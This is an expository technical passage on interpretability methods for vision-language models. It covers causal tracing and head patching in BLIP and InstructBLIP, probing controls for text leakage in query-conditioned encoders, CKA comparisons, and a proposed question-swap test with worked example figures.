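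Closing a gate shows that a layer matters but not what the layer transfers, because it cuts off every text position from the whole image. Patching can be more selective. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used it to trace failures in combining text and image to the middle and late cross-attention layers of generative models.

### Causal tracing in BLIP

The first tool for this kind of tracing in a vision-language model was built for BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that reads the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that writes the answer. Its patch features don't depend on the question, so the question affects only how those features are read.

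Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran BLIP three times on each image and question. The first run was normal. In the second, they multiplied the image's 577 patch embeddings by random noise, which usually made the answer wrong. The third was the same as the second, except that they restored one vector, at one question token and one layer, from the normal run. With $p$ for the probability of the correct answer, they measured the recovery as

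$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the three probabilities were 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoring one vector, $\Gamma$ would be 0.5, so restoring that vector alone would recover half of the probability lost to the noise.

Palit and colleagues averaged the results over 200 questions about colour, which BLIP answered well. Only the last of the 12 layers in the question encoder and the last three in the decoder had much effect. They suggested that BLIP might process language and vision independently until the end, or that its last layers might override earlier ones that also contribute.

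Another possible explanation is that BLIP's question encoder reads the image again in each layer, and in the third run the image is still corrupted. A vector restored in layer 2 therefore takes in more noise in every later layer, while one restored in the last layer does not. This would make early layers look less important than they are. Repeated cross-attention is easy to locate in the model, but its effect is harder to trace by restoring a single vector.

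The results also depend on how the image is corrupted. Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced the noise with a second real photograph that differs in one respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. With these pairs, BLIP's middle layers had clear effects, while with noise, again only the last layers did. Noise pushes the embeddings far from anything in the model's training, so the original finding was probably due in large part to the use of noise.

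They then patched individual cross-attention heads on three datasets, corrupting either the image or the text. Only three of BLIP's 144 heads had effects more than two standard deviations above average across all the tasks.

| Head | When it matters | What its attention map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text corrupted | Links a word to the patches that show the thing |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image corrupted | Attends away from the thing the word names |
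| Layer 0, head 11 | Text corrupted | Attends less to a few uninformative patches that otherwise dominate |

The first of these heads also linked the names of emotions to the mouth in photographs of faces. This is the best case for using cross-attention maps to interpret a model, because the researchers established that the heads matter before looking at where they attend. The labels are still partly guesswork, because patching shows that a head affects the answer but not that it does so by linking words to objects.

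In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both image and text mostly just moved attention away from dominant patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads connect words to the image and self-attention heads don't. But their comparison isn't quite even. They drew BLIP's attention maps from the word for the correct answer, such as "puppy", which has an obvious counterpart in the picture. They drew LLaVA's from the marker that opens the model's reply, which has no such counterpart. LLaVA is also far larger than BLIP and was trained differently.

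### One image, many codes

None of these studies involved visual features that change with the question. With a query-independent encoder, a researcher has to work out only once what a photograph's features contain, whereas a conditioned encoder produces a different set of features for each question. The system in *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) stops producing tokens once it has captured enough information for the query, so two questions about one image can yield sequences of different lengths that don't line up token by token.

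Probing 12 layers for one property takes 12 linear probes if the features are fixed, but 600 if they depend on the question and the researcher trains a separate set for each of 50 questions. Reusing a probe across questions can give the wrong result, as the Q-Former example shows. Suppose a probe uses the second number in the output vector to detect whether the image contains a collar. The figures come from the same invented vectors, with the collar patch set to $(0,0)$ when there is no collar.

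| Question in the Q-Former | Collar present | No collar | Halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar question | 3.734 | 3.000 | 3.367 |
| Fence question | 1.178 | 1.000 | 1.089 |

Under either question, the number is higher when there is a collar, so the encoding still contains information about the collar. But a probe trained under the collar question, with its threshold at 3.367, would classify every image encoded under the fence question as "no collar". A researcher might conclude that the fence question had made the model discard this information, when it had only changed the threshold needed to read it.

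The opposite mistake is to attribute a probe's result to the image when it comes from the question. In the table, the question changes the number by about 2 and the collar changes it by less than 1. If the training data pair collar questions mostly with dogs that wear collars, a probe could predict whether a dog wears a collar almost perfectly by detecting which question the Q-Former received.

A text-only control measures how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the question alone. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on the question's text vectors or, better, on the visual tokens that the model produces from the same question and a blank image. If the main probe is right 85% of the time and the blank-image probe 78% (invented figures), only 7 points depend on the image. Pairing each question with equal numbers of images for each possible answer also helps, because the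 question alone then can't predict the answer better than chance.

Models with fixed visual features need the control in fewer places. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes probes on Llama 3.2 at two stages. Probes on the vision encoder received all 1,601 patch vectors from a layer, about two million numbers. They can't decode the prompt, because it never enters the encoder. Probes on the language model received its vectors at the prompt's positions, so they can decode the prompt. In QA-ViT or TIE, a probe on the vision encoder could decode it too.

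Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Palit and colleagues cite the argument that this doesn't establish whether the model uses the information. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) adds that results depend on the probe's design and can reflect spurious correlations.

### Comparing features across questions

Another way to study a question's effect is to measure how similar the features are for two different questions. The Q-Former's outputs for the fence and collar questions, $(3.734, 1.178)$ and $(1.178, 3.734)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.57. With a blank image, the outputs are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and their similarity is already 0.60. The lower similarity of 0.57 is therefore not strong evidence on its own that the question redirects what the model extracts from the image, and any such measurement needs the blank image as a baseline.

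Agarwal and colleagues used a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two sets of vectors for the same images by asking whether images that lie close together in one set also do so in the other. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one image, each column has its average subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They compared features with and without a caption at increasing strengths of text guidance. Every part of the network that they examined changed substantially, and the outputs of its attention blocks changed most.

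Because CKA subtracts the averages, it doesn't change when a question adds the same vector to the features of every image. That is the simplest kind of text leakage, and it would lower the cosine similarity. Someone who encodes a thousand photographs under the fence question and again under the collar question can therefore use CKA to discount it. This doesn't work for the diffusion experiment, because each image had its own caption, so the leaked text varied with the image.

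### Intervening in a Q-Former model

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes causal tracing in multimodal models as still relatively limited. Wang, Hu and Jiang applied it to InstructBLIP-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in the language model, which in InstructBLIP runs after the Q-Former.

They used 12,647 questions with two possible answers and edited only the relevant part of each image, for example by turning a red object green. They kept the cases where the model answered correctly for the original image but incorrectly for the edited one, then patched vectors from the original image's run into the edited image's run. In both models, patching the image positions had the most effect in the early layers. The question positions mattered more in later layers, by which point visual information had moved into the text positions.

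This design controls for text leakage. Because the question is the same in both runs, any text that InstructBLIP's visual tokens carry is largely the same, so the difference between the runs must start with the image. For the same reason, the design cannot show what the question contributes to the visual tokens.

They also removed individual attention heads by replacing each one's output with the average of the other heads in its layer.

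| InstructBLIP-7B | Attributes | Objects | Relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 79.46 | 93.12 | 88.55 | 87.04 |
| Ten random heads removed | 79.34 | 93.04 | 89.50 | 87.29 |
| Ten most helpful removed | 77.85 | 91.08 | 77.84 | 82.26 |
| Ten most harmful removed | 82.78 | 95.24 | 94.52 | 90.85 |

Relations between objects depended most on a few heads. Removing the helpful heads lowered scores by an average of 4.8 points for InstructBLIP and 2.4 for LLaVA. This difference doesn't measure how interpretable the two designs are, because the models also differ in their data and training. Wang and colleagues identified the heads using the same questions they tested them on, which probably inflates the effects somewhat. When they chose and rescaled LLaVA's heads using a tenth of the data, the improvement was 2.7 points instead of 5.5.

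A more direct test of the Q-Former would remove its output vectors one at a time. The nearest published examples come from tokenizers, which compress an image or video into a small set of vectors and then reconstruct it from them. *TrackTok* (2026) removes one token at a time from a compressed video and assigns each pixel to the token whose removal affects it most. With ordinary learned query vectors, each token mainly controlled a fixed tile of the frame, so a token's identity indicated location more than meaning. The Q-Former's vectors may be different because it is trained to produce useful answers, not to reconstruct pixels accurately.

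*Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?* (2026) replaces each token of an image code with a randomly chosen one and maps the resulting change. Some tokens were inactive, and their maps were spread evenly over the whole picture, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that they encode something global. A removal study on a Q-Former would therefore have to record the size of each effect as well as its location.

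It would also have to allow for duplication. If two of the 32 vectors both carry the collar's colour, removing only one changes nothing, and testing every pair takes 496 runs. In a conditioned Q-Former, one vector could also carry the collar under one question and the fence under another, so giving any vector a fixed label requires testing it under many questions.

Comparing two ways of replacing a vector can separate the effect of its image content from that of the leaked wording. Replacing the vector with its average over many images under the same question removes what is specific to the image but keeps the leaked wording. Averaging over many questions as well removes both. If the second replacement does more damage than the first, the language model was relying partly on the wording.

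### The question-swap test

Patching usually compares two images under the same question. To study counting, *Getting to the Point* (2026) replaces one image's visual vectors with another's, layer by layer, and records how often the model keeps its original answer. One can study query conditioning by keeping the image and changing the question instead.

InstructBLIP, QA-ViT, TIE and iGVLM all send the question to both the visual pathway and the language model, but their architectures allow the two to receive different questions. An experiment could pair each image with two questions, A and B, about different parts of the picture, and test all four combinations of question to the visual pathway and question to the language model. Answers would always be scored against the question the language model receives.

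| Image | Question in the visual pathway | Language model answers A | Language model answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | A | 70 | 58 |
| Real | B | 54 | 66 |
| Blank | A | 36 | 31 |
| Blank | B | 32 | 35 |

For question A, matched conditioning raises the score from 54 to 70, and for question B from 58 to 66. With $S_{vl}$ for the score when the visual pathway receives $v$ and the language model receives $l$, the average effect of matching is

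$$M = \tfrac12\big[(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})\big] = \tfrac12\,(136 - 112) = 12.$$

This formula cancels two differences between the questions that could distort the result. One question may be harder, but each appears equally often on both sides. One question, perhaps because it asks for detail, may also produce visual features that are better for answering either question. In the table, the features made for A average 64 and those made for B average 60, and the formula cancels this advantage too.

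A blank image contains no visual evidence to select, so any effect of matching must come from text. Here that effect is $\tfrac12(71-63)=4$ points. It could arise if the wrong question in the visual tokens distracts the language model. Subtracting it from the effect with real images leaves 8 points as an estimate of what conditioning contributes through the image. This is only an estimate because leaked text may have a different effect when the model also has real visual evidence. The blank image, a grey square, is also an unusual input, so an unrelated photograph would make a good second control.

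The answers can reveal leakage more directly. If the visual pathway receives the collar question while the language model receives "What is the man leaning on?" and replies "red", the collar question has probably reached the language model through the visual tokens.

Adding a row in which the visual pathway receives a neutral request would show whether the right question helps or the wrong one hurts, which the four real-image scores can't distinguish. Suppose the model scores 64 on A and 62 on B with that request, an average of 63. Matched questions average 68 and mismatched ones 56, so the right question raises the score by 5 points and the wrong one lowers it by 7. Part of that drop may occur because the language model wasn't trained on mismatched visual tokens. Giving the visual pathway a paraphrase of the real question would show whether any difference in wording lowers the score.

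Thirukovalluru and colleagues have published part of this test. They ran TIE with a generic request, which gives a neutral score to compare with the matched one, but they have not published a mismatched score.

In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, the question never enters the visual pathway, so both rows for the real image would be identical and $M$ would be exactly zero. The test can't be applied to LIVE, because its encoder is the only part that receives the question. For the other models, the test needs no retraining, but it may need many items. If two conditions give different results on 10% of $N$ independent items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. A 12-point effect would be clear from a few hundred items, but detecting a half-point effect at two standard errors would take about 16,000.
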